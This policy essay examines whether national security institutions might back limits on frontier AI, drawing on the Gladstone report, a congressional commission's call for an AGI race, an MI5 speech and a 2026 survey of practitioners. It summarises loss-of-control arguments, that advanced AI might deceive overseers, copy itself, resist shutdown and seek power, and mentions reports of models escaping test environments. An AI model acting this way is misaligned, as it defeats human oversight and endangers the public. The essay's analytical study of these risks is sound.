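# Whether national security institutions could come to favor restraint on frontier AI

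## Who the institutions are and what restraint could mean

National security institutions are a state's armed forces, its intelligence and security services, its defense and arms-control offices, and the commissions and contractors that advise them. Analysts usually expect them to push for faster development of artificial intelligence (AI), because a general who thinks a rival army will soon have better AI wants better AI first. But the people in these institutions also spend their careers on threats to the state's survival. If they came to believe that AI systems could escape human control and become such a threat, they might support limits on building them. Whether that could happen depends a good deal on which people and which limits are involved.

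### Frontier AI and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including models that their developers have not released. US policy also has a narrower category, "covered frontier models". Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for deciding which systems qualify, based on what they can do in cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety (giving AI human values, for example) to AI security (protecting it from threats such as cyberattacks). The US government can therefore treat a model as a security concern because of its hacking ability alone, whether or not its operators could stop it.

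Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. In US government documents since September 2026, the word often just means AI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Trump ordered every department and agency that month to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that some agencies still use the old term. One of the White House's "super intelligence" initiatives is a competition for children. An American official who talks about the risks of superintelligence may therefore mean the risks of today's chatbots.

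Loss of control is harder to define. Here it means a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Under that definition, people can passively cede control, or AI systems can actively undermine the measures meant to contain them.

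The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deals mainly with the active route, which it says would require three things. A system would need certain abilities, such as carrying out long plans, deceiving its overseers and copying itself to new machines. It would need a propensity to use them against its operators' intentions, either because somebody directed it to or because training left it with the wrong goals. It would also need an opportunity, such as a role in running a power grid with permission to act there. The report concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, based on the observation that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks, which has not held up well. It also concluded that the evidence could not show whether later systems would pose such a risk, so security planners face a danger whose likelihood and timing nobody can tell them.

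They also have no agreed definition of loss of control to plan around. In a study for the AI testing group Apollo Research, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared existing definitions and found no consensus. Gladstone AI, a contractor that wrote a 2024 report for the State Department, reserves the term for a future AI so capable that it escapes every human effort to contain its impact. RAND, a research organization that advises the US military, applies it whenever human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous general-purpose system. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would include any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that would cover a fair number of ordinary software faults.

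Stix and colleagues propose sorting cases by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. Their mildest category, "deviation", covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. A defense planner would probably begin to see the problem as part of the job at the bounded level, since they set its lower threshold at the amount of economic damage that US agencies already use to identify a national-level event.

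The phrase "loss of control" can also mislead, because defense documents used it long before anyone applied it to AI. Stix and colleagues found it used there for an adversary gaining control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, the theft of information, interference with command and control, and mishaps in air combat. An officer who warns about losing control of AI may mean that a foreign intelligence service will steal it, which is a reason to guard the technology and perhaps to build more of it.

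### Who speaks for the institutions

A statement about AI from "the national security community" could come from any of four kinds of people, and it matters which.

The actions of serving officials are strong evidence of what their institutions favor, because these officials hold budgets, sign contracts and make requests that companies find hard to refuse. Their public statements are weaker evidence, because they are expected to keep to current policy, and their silence proves very little. Retired officials know how people in these institutions reason and can speak freely, but they no longer have official power, and some have since taken posts with companies or campaigns that have a stake in the answer.

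Advisers make recommendations that officials may or may not adopt. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended speeding up the development of artificial general intelligence through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. That recommendation does not establish the Pentagon's view, and neither do adviser reports that point toward limits.

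Elected leaders can overrule national security institutions, either for or against restraint. Agencies must follow these leaders' formal orders but not their remarks. In December 2026 Trump said of AI, as quoted by Giella, "Sometimes it might be too super", and added that some care was in order. That remark is much weaker evidence of US policy than a signed directive.

Serving officials are already involved in the classified tests of frontier models. Executive Order 14409 lists the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-breaking service, first among the bodies responsible for the tests, which also include the Defense Department.

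### Five forms of restraint

Restraint is any deliberate limit on AI. Such limits have little in common, and the natural way to rank them is by how much development they would stop.

The mildest form of restraint is a limit on particular uses. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to allow uses of its technology that could extend to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut contracts with the company as a result, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. So a national security institution resisted even this kind of limit when a supplier tried to impose it.

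A government can limit who may use a model without stopping the developer from training a stronger one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The company then switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). When the ban ended some weeks later, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 went back only to a select group of US organizations with federal approval (Newsday, 2026).

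A limit on one line of research goes further, because it restricts work inside the laboratory. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the Trump administration asked AI companies in 2026 to pause work that might help break encryption, though the NSA has pushed back on such reports (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett, 2026).

A limit on pace would slow frontier development as a whole. For example, a law could require every developer to wait six months after finishing a model, while outside testers examined it, before starting to train a more capable one. Executive Order 14409 is much weaker. It invites companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary and can delay only a model's release.

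A halt would stop frontier development, either temporarily or permanently. For example, the United States and China could sign a treaty in which both agree not to train models more capable than the ones they already have.

An institution can support one of these without supporting the others, because the reasons for them differ and sometimes conflict. A government that keeps foreigners away from its best model may be protecting a lead, which would give it a strong reason to oppose a limit on pace. A government can also want controllable systems and want them quickly. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the executive order, directs the security agencies to accelerate their use of AI and to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it also requires the systems they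 adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

### Why a security framing usually means speed

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of how an issue becomes a security matter, a process it calls securitization. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something with a claim to survive, usually the state, faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and normally unacceptable measures such as secrecy, special powers and the use of force become legitimate. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", and many moves fail. The size of a danger does not determine whether people come to treat it as a security threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) gives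 the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism does but have never prompted comparable emergency powers.

Under this theory, exceptional measures need not speed up a technology. An emergency could also justify a ban. The measures are expected to bring speed because security institutions tend to name a rival state as the threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts on AI and distinguished a language of threat, with an adversary and a call for urgent action, from a language of risk, with diffuse dangers that regulators manage over time. In a 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34 percent. The report referred to China 696 times. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive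 order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.60 percent and regulation for 20.32 percent.

The contrast fits the idea that defense bodies focus on adversaries and civilian departments on hazards, but the evidence is thin. The sample is small, and most of the texts that emphasize threats date from Trump's first term, while most of those that emphasize risks date from Biden's. The difference may therefore reflect the administration as much as the institution.

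When governments see the threat as a rival state, slowing down looks like surrender. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that if policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible, because a choice with several reasonable answers has become a question of national survival. Companies also appeal to national security. In 2025, Amazon told the US government that open markets and "technological dynamism" best served it. Rival states see the acceleration, cannot tell whether it is defensive, and accelerate too.

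Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the outcome depends on how a state frames the threat and which measures it picks. Their best example is biological weapons. The United States gave up its program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and other states also dismantled theirs out of national interest before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. They suggest that the risk of losing control over AI could motivate restraint in a similar way, since a loss of control would endanger each state individually as well as all of them together.

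Most of this scholarship is about the United States, and other governments may respond to the same alarm with different policies. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that all three tend to treat AI as a security issue but that their responses depend on local institutions. In China, officials treat threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, which has led to comprehensive, state-centered regulation.

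### Four judgments

For a national security institution to favor limits on frontier AI because it fears loss of control, its leaders would have to reach four judgments:

1. Loss of control is a real threat.
2. Their own country's projects can cause it, and not only a rival's.
3. Limits would lower the danger.
4. A rival would not profit from the limits.

Someone can hold the first judgment without the second. An agency that believed only Chinese laboratories were careless enough to lose control of a system would have reason to sabotage them or to build such a system first, but no reason to slow American work. The second judgment is uncomfortable for an institution whose business is threats from abroad.

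The third is less obvious than it looks. An official might accept the danger and still think that the way to reduce it is to study more powerful models, which means building them. Stix and colleagues argue that the threat would remain even if the problem of giving AI the right goals were solved, because malfunctions could still trigger it. Yet most of their recommendations concern where an AI system works and what it has permission to do. An agency could follow all of them and accept strict limits on use without slowing development.

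The fourth judgment depends on how close behind the other side is, whether it fears the same thing, and whether anyone could tell if it cheated.

The weaker forms of restraint do not require all four judgments. A commander who accepts the first and a modest version of the third can keep an unreliable system away from weapons, whatever a rival does. Fear of theft or misuse is enough to justify a limit on access, without any of the four. A halt would require all four, and so would a limit on pace that one country adopted alone. Evidence about what these institutions say and do is therefore relevant only to the extent that it bears on at least one of the judgments.

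## Official reports that class advanced AI with weapons of mass destruction

A US government office that works on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) paid Gladstone AI, a four-person contractor, to study whether loss of control over advanced AI threatens the state. The resulting report, from February 2024, makes one of the most detailed arguments that it does, though the office did not endorse the argument. The report proposed licensing the most advanced AI models and banning the largest. Nine months later, a commission created by Congress recommended a crash program to build advanced AI.

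### A question from the nonproliferation bureau

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI startup, began briefing US officials on the dangers of AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found interest at the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. The brothers' company, Gladstone, won the $250,000 contract.

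The comparison with WMD was therefore already part of the question. An office that tracks such weapons wanted to know whether AI belonged on its list, so it is not very surprising that the answer used the office's own terms.

The brothers and their co-author Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, spent thirteen months on the work and talked to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud computing companies and contacts at the frontier laboratories. They delivered the report on February 26, 2024, and it became public on March 11, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The first page carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a department official confirmed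 the commission and stressed the same point. The episode is therefore modest evidence about the department, showing only that one bureau thought the question was worth a quarter of a million dollars in 2022.

### From competition between laboratories to WMD-like risk

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) begins with the economics of the AI industry. The leading laboratories had all said that they meant or expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of the decade or sooner. The report defines AGI as a system that can outperform people in every economically and strategically relevant domain. The first company to build it could expect most of the profits. A laboratory therefore gains immediately from making its systems larger and gains little from safety or security work that brings in no revenue, even if its executives are worried about the risks.

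Neglected security leads to the first category of risk, weaponization. A foreign government could steal a model from its American developer and turn it against the United States, or someone could misuse a freely released model. Either could lead to biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to attacks by swarms of robots. In a companion document quoted by Egan, Gladstone imagines a user typing a one-line order to crash the North American electric grid and getting a response good enough to do it. Here Gladstone likens AI to WMD in the scale of the damage it could do. WORLD's *Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI* quotes the full report as predicting that AI systems "can and will be weaponized in many ways".

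Neglected safety research leads to the second category, loss of control. The reasoning is that an AI system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, so a sufficiently advanced one will act to prevent that, whatever its goal. It would seek power for much the same reason. According to the report, there is reason to believe that advanced systems built with the techniques of 2024 might be uncontrollable and might "behave adversarially to human beings by default" (quoted in TIME).

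The last step is proliferation. As chips, methods and models spread, more groups can weaponize a system or lose control of one. Governments may also start racing each other to build their own AGI, which would bring back the pressure to cut corners. Harris and colleagues expect such a race to make wars and "WMD-scale fatal accidents" more likely.

The steps in the Gladstone report's argument are not equally strong. The economic ones need only ordinary assumptions about companies, and the theft of valuable software is a familiar problem. The step to loss of control was theoretical when the report was written, and the report acknowledged that the degree of risk was uncertain and that there was no direct evidence for or against it. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reviewed the report in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), thinks it also defined the danger too narrowly, because it considered only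 systems that escape after training gives them the wrong goals. He expects people to hand over control as well, each for reasons that make sense in their own situation, because those who delegate more to machines will outcompete those who delegate less. That pressure would apply to armies as much as to companies.

### The plan

Harris and colleagues organized their proposals into five "lines of effort", in an order meant to let the early ones buy time for the later ones:

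1. Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose interim safeguards on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and control the supply chain for advanced AI, chips included.
2. Agencies would train their staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans.
3. The government would fund research into making advanced AI safe, including methods that would still work on AGI, and would develop safety and security standards.
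4. From about the fourth year, Congress would put the safeguards on a permanent footing, with a licensing agency called the Frontier AI Systems Administration and with civil and criminal liability.
5. The United States would seek to write the safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would verify compliance, and a group of allies would jointly control the supply chain.

Unlike the second and third, which would restrain nobody, the fourth would limit the pace of AI development and allow the government to halt it. As TIME describes it, Congress would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Above a second, lower threshold, a company would need the agency's permission to train a model and again to deploy it. Publishing the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone could then copy and run)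 might become a crime punishable by prison. The agency could raise the ceiling as evidence of safety came in, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. In Mowshowitz's account, its emergency powers would range from suspending one company's license to imposing a general moratorium, and companies could sue for their losses if the order proved unjustified.

The report sets the thresholds using what it calls the AI breakout timeline, the time a given actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current best. Nuclear analysts make a similar estimate, called breakout time, of how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. The report's worked example aims to keep the timeline for matching GPT-4, then among the strongest models, at eighteen months under worst-case assumptions.

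Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Doing that in eighteen months, or about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, would require some 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, could in theory perform about 10¹⁵ per second. At 40 percent of that rate, roughly 1,100 chips would be enough. A regulator would therefore have to know about every unlicensed cluster of that size, at a time when Meta alone was assembling 350,000 such chips.

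Readers disagreed about where the ban would fall. Mowshowitz took the report's illustrative figures to mean a first set of duties at 10²³ operations, strict security at 10²⁴ and prohibition at 10²⁵, which would have put GPT-4 in the prohibited tier. TIME described an example with the ceiling just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers only illustrated how to work out a consistent set of thresholds, since any specific figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat the examples as proposals despite the disclaimers, and he was probably right. He broadly agreed with the report about the danger, but he would not have put a ban below 10²⁷ and thought 10²⁸ more likely, which is up to a thousand times the limit he read in the report.

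### The evidence and what became of the proposals

Mowshowitz, a friendly reviewer who had believed most of the report's picture before he read it, judged that it would fail to persuade an informed skeptic. The report relied on accounts from three of roughly 200 contacts to show that the laboratories had no adequate defenses against loss of control. A skeptic could fairly suppose that these were the three most worried contacts. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own laboratory was unprepared.

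The probability estimates are even weaker. Gladstone privately asked experts at frontier laboratories how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. According to Egan, Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias. The outcome was also so vague that, as Mowshowitz pointed out, an AI effort that swung a presidential election might count. The fact that 2024 passed without an AI catastrophe does little to test the estimates, because even the highest one left an 80 percent chance that no such incident would occur.

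The authors had interests of their own. Gladstone earned money by briefing officials about AI, and the plan called for much more education of officials. Beall had left the company before the report came out, and on the day of its release he launched a political committee to campaign for AI safety laws. On the other hand, the brothers came from the startup world and were proposing to upend it, which seems unlikely to win them business there.

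Nobody outside the State Department seems to know whether the bureau added AI to its list. TIME asked and got no answer. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the ban without some outside shock. He noted that existing policy used computing thresholds to decide which developers faced extra monitoring and rules, but set no level above which training a model was illegal.

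The ban has made no progress, and on two other points the Trump administration did the opposite of what Gladstone had advised. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes how the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models. CNAS (2025), a defense think tank, notes that Trump had also rescinded the previous administration's global framework for controlling chip exports and had begun to promote American AI abroad. But the Action Plan also provided for federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, a section that Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The classified testing that Trump ordered in June 2026 follows the same approach.

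Companies that Gladstone wanted to regulate have since proposed some of the discarded ideas themselves, and by 2026 a federal safety regime for frontier models was no longer a fringe idea. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists loss of control alongside cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats as a target for federal rules. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). There is no sign that either company took the idea from Gladstone, and companies have obvious reasons to write their own regulatory proposals.

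### The commission that recommended a race

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called, in its first recommendation, for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report. Under the recommendation, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which requires American factories to fill an order before others.

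The commissioners argued that a country with a lead in a technology that rewards the first mover would tip the balance of power and gain the economic benefits far into the century. They also found that the United States was already ahead in AI models, in computing power and, with its allies, in advanced chips. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained the urgency in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that the country should assume China might surprise it at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China had pulled ahead. That position is hard to refute because evidence of an American lead can never count against it.

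Axios also asked Kuiken about loss of control. He acknowledged that there were "definitely risks along the way", but he mainly answered that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

Kuiken's answer compares two possible owners of AGI, which settles the matter only if whoever builds AGI can control it. Harris and colleagues thought that nobody could yet count on this. If they are right, winning the race might leave the United States no safer than losing it. But if the builder can control AGI, as Kuiken assumed, their licensing scheme risks letting a worse government get it first. The two reports disagree on the second of the four judgments, that a country's own projects can cause the disaster, but otherwise they overlap a good deal. Both treat AGI as something that could upset the balance of power, and both call for Washington to take charge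 of it and for tighter controls on what China can get.

Gladstone returned to the idea of a national project in April 2025, in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The Harris brothers asked what it would take to build superintelligence securely under government direction, and found existing laboratories and data centers badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. They treated controlling the AI itself as part of the project's security, along with defending against foreign agents. Readers could take these problems as reasons not to start the project, but those already committed to the race could equally take them as requirements to meet.

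The commission's focus has since shifted. Its chair is now Randall Schriver, who defended the AGI program to Axios alongside Kuiken, and Kuiken is vice chair. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners want independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations before anyone uses Chinese open models for critical infrastructure, national security work or sensitive personal data. These measures look a lot like Gladstone's, but they apply only to a rival's models. Radio Free Asia's summary of the recommendations does not mention an AGI program.

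### What serving security services have said

On October 16, 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told an invited audience at its London headquarters that MI5 needed to study the possible future danger of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Few serving intelligence chiefs have spoken as directly about loss of control in the sense used here, in which the AI itself escapes human control.

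They were also a small part of what he said. The full text, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), covers terrorism first, then Russia, Iran and China. McCallum turns to AI near the end as "one last risk", beginning with its uses by terrorists and hostile states and its benefits to MI5's own investigators. In the eight sentences on control, he calls himself a "tech optimist", distances himself from "Hollywood movie scenarios", and says that one would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about the matter. He does not ask for limits on anything. The speech is good evidence that a serving security chief takes the first of the four judgments seriously as a possibility, but it provides no evidence about the other three.

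Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted his words in a question to the government on keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable", which the House of Lords scheduled for debate in January 2026. A House of Lords Library briefing for the debate listed what Britain was already doing. The AI Security Institute had one team working on ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another funding research on giving them the right aims. The government had also commissioned RAND to study how to handle a loss of control emergency. In July 2025 RAND recommended an agreed definition, criteria for detecting such an event, and plans for escalation and containment. These measures prepared for the danger but did not restrain the technology that might cause it. The governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but ministers had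 not published a bill.

American intelligence agencies have instead emphasized competition with China. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. An official who reads that warning is more likely to ask for a larger budget than for limits on AI.

### Where the WMD comparison helps and where it fails

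Calling AI a WMD-like risk has a practical appeal for people who want limits, because governments already have offices and policies for controlling WMD. The Harris brothers spent most of a year looking for an office that would accept responsibility for AI before finding one among the nonproliferation staff. Nonproliferation policy already has counterparts to most of the main instruments in their plan: export controls on hardware, a treaty, an international agency to verify it, and a suppliers' group of friendly states. The comparison also makes secrecy about dangerous knowledge respectable, so a proposal to ban the publication of model weights no longer sounds absurd. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* also invokes nuclear proliferation in calling for a serious discussion of the limits of openness.

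Comparing AI to weapons of mass destruction also suits a national security audience. Mowshowitz observes that people in the field tend to think in concrete scenarios, and that many of them can imagine only scenarios with a foreign human enemy. They can picture an enemy using a stolen model to help design a pathogen, but not an American model escaping its American developer's control. So the comparison gets AI onto the agenda as a potential weapon, and loss of control has to be raised afterward.

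RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, which Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published in February 2025, shows how many different problems the WMD label can cover. It lists sudden "wonder weapons", broad shifts in national power, amateurs who gain the ability to make WMD, artificial entities with agency, and instability between states. WMD in the ordinary sense appear in the third problem and loss of control in the fourth. A crash program might help a country with the first two while making the fourth worse.

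The most obvious difference between AI and a nerve agent is commercial value. Banning nerve gas deprives an economy of very little, but an AI model that worries a nonproliferation officer also writes software and reads medical scans. Harris and colleagues paraphrase a safety researcher at an AI laboratory who expected the risk to be most acute just as the technology seemed ready to deliver its greatest benefits. Commercial value does not by itself rule out limits, since the Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into ordinary civilian factories, but it ensures that any limit on AI will have rich and respectable opponents.

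Inspectors of nuclear sites can also measure a physical quantity, the enrichment of uranium. Power reactors usually run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. For AI, the nearest substitute is computing power, but the same amount produces more capable models as methods improve. Gladstone acknowledged that if algorithms keep getting more efficient, dangerous models will need fewer and fewer chips, until controlling chips no longer works. It therefore suggested that the new agency might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, and conceded that this could harm American industry and prove unworkable. Readers of Mowshowitz's review added that a legal cap on computing power would itself push researchers to get more out of each operation. The second trigger, a test score, has also aged badly. One of Gladstone's example tiers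 would have applied strict security to any model scoring 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI, and small free models soon passed that mark.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that an AI system might not obey its owner. A warhead does nothing until somebody gives an order, so deterrence and nonproliferation work by influencing the people who could give the order or keeping the warhead from them. A state that thinks of AI in this way will want to deny it to others and keep some for itself, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five states that have the bomb and forbids it to the other members. Gladstone's plan leans in that direction, with its supply chain regime for allies, and Mowshowitz asked why China would ever sign up to it. But if an AI system might not obey its owner, keeping some for oneself is part of the danger, and the argument for limits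 applies first to the leading state.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since a pathogen can infect the population of the country that releases it. But the governments that gave up biological weapons did not have to close a profitable industry to do so.

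## What national security practitioners say when asked

One intelligence chief's speech and one contractor's report are weak evidence of what a very large profession thinks. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on nuclear and cyber risks, asked 111 people about AI, most of whom had worked for the US government. They took loss of control seriously but split almost evenly between favoring speed and favoring safety. IST does not seem to have asked them whether frontier development should slow down or stop. A few retired officials have answered that question publicly, and RAND has run officials through simulated crises in which AI systems escape.

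### Who answered the survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey for which IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, for which IST offered $150. About 87 percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

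Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch event that many respondents were still in government (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The published results do not separate them from the former officials, though a difference between the two groups would be the best available clue to what the institutions themselves think.

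IST recruited respondents through its own professional contacts and then through people those contacts suggested. Because this is a convenience sample, the percentages describe only the 111 people who answered and cannot be generalized to the profession. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is surely a higher share than in the profession as a whole.

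The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the report. IST's policy is that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and the full report openly describes its weaknesses. A funder with a cause can still influence which questions get asked and which answers get publicity.

The timing probably had the opposite effect. The Institute for Security and Technology stopped collecting answers for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) less than a week before the first public reports that summer of AI models breaking out of their test environments. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said in the report that she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. The respondents were probably more worried than their colleagues, but less worried than they would have been by September.

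### The odds of losing control

The median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but few answers were close to that figure. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent and clustered toward the ends of that range. Still, 87 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

IST has misstated this figure in its own summaries. In the press release, it reported the median estimate as the share of respondents, 33 percent, who expected the event to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the median estimate was only a one-in-three chance.

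It is also unclear what respondents thought they were estimating. The full report describes the event as AI operating outside human control. The press release adds that people have "no way to regain it", which makes the event much worse and would bring it close to the strict definition in the Singapore Consensus. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not reproduce the questionnaire, so readers cannot tell which version respondents saw.

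Their other answers suggest that many had in mind something less severe than human extinction. Only 26 percent put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10 percent or higher. Most of the rest gave lower figures, typically between 1 and 5 percent, and a majority put the risk of human extinction within fifty years below 1 percent. As a group, they considered loss of control fairly likely within ten years but mass death unlikely within twenty-four, so they must expect that most losses of control would not cause mass death. Perhaps they were picturing the damaging but containable kind that Stix and colleagues call bounded.

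Respondents were split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. Several commented that the government had no framework for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, also answered a question about an AI system that goes beyond its assigned role in cyberspace, and whether its operators could rein it in. None was highly confident that they could, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent thought it depended entirely on how the system was built.

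When respondents picked the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Only 39 percent chose loss of control, in the form of humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, and the same share chose security flaws in AI systems. People with these priorities have more reason to protect American models than to slow the labs that build them.

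The ranking may understate concern about control. Gradually ceding agency is a passive way to lose control, and a respondent who feared a system that resists its operators might not have chosen that option. The order also changed when IST asked about AI in the US military. AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command was the most common concern, with 62 percent placing it in their top three, and adversary AI that erodes American superiority came third. These practitioners' main worry seems to shift from rivals to control when the question moves from the country as a whole to the systems their own side will operate.

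### The 61 percent

IST's headline finding was that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, say they got the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton. In 1942 Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

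The figure combines answers to two questions. Respondents estimated the probability of the catastrophe described above, with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. They also said how high a risk of catastrophe people should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. They answered both questions by choosing a range, such as 1 percent to under 5 percent. On the second question, 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to set one.

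Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Comparing each person's two answers gives this result:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61 percent is therefore about 34 people, fewer than a third of those who took the survey. The nine who chose the same range twice could belong on either side. Someone who picked 1 to 5 percent for both might put the risk at 2 percent and the threshold at 4. Only 25 of the 56 clearly placed the risk above their threshold, so one chart heading in the report, which states that most experts did, is wrong.

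Those 25 answers are still remarkable because, taken literally, they mean that pursuing AI leadership carries more risk than it is worth, and many of the people who gave them have presumably spent years helping their country stay ahead of rivals. But the respondents may not have drawn that conclusion, since the first question covered a catastrophe caused by anybody's AI, including a terrorist's or China's. A respondent with those dangers in mind could put the risk well above the limit and still think that American leadership reduces it. The survey did not test whether respondents thought American projects were part of the danger.

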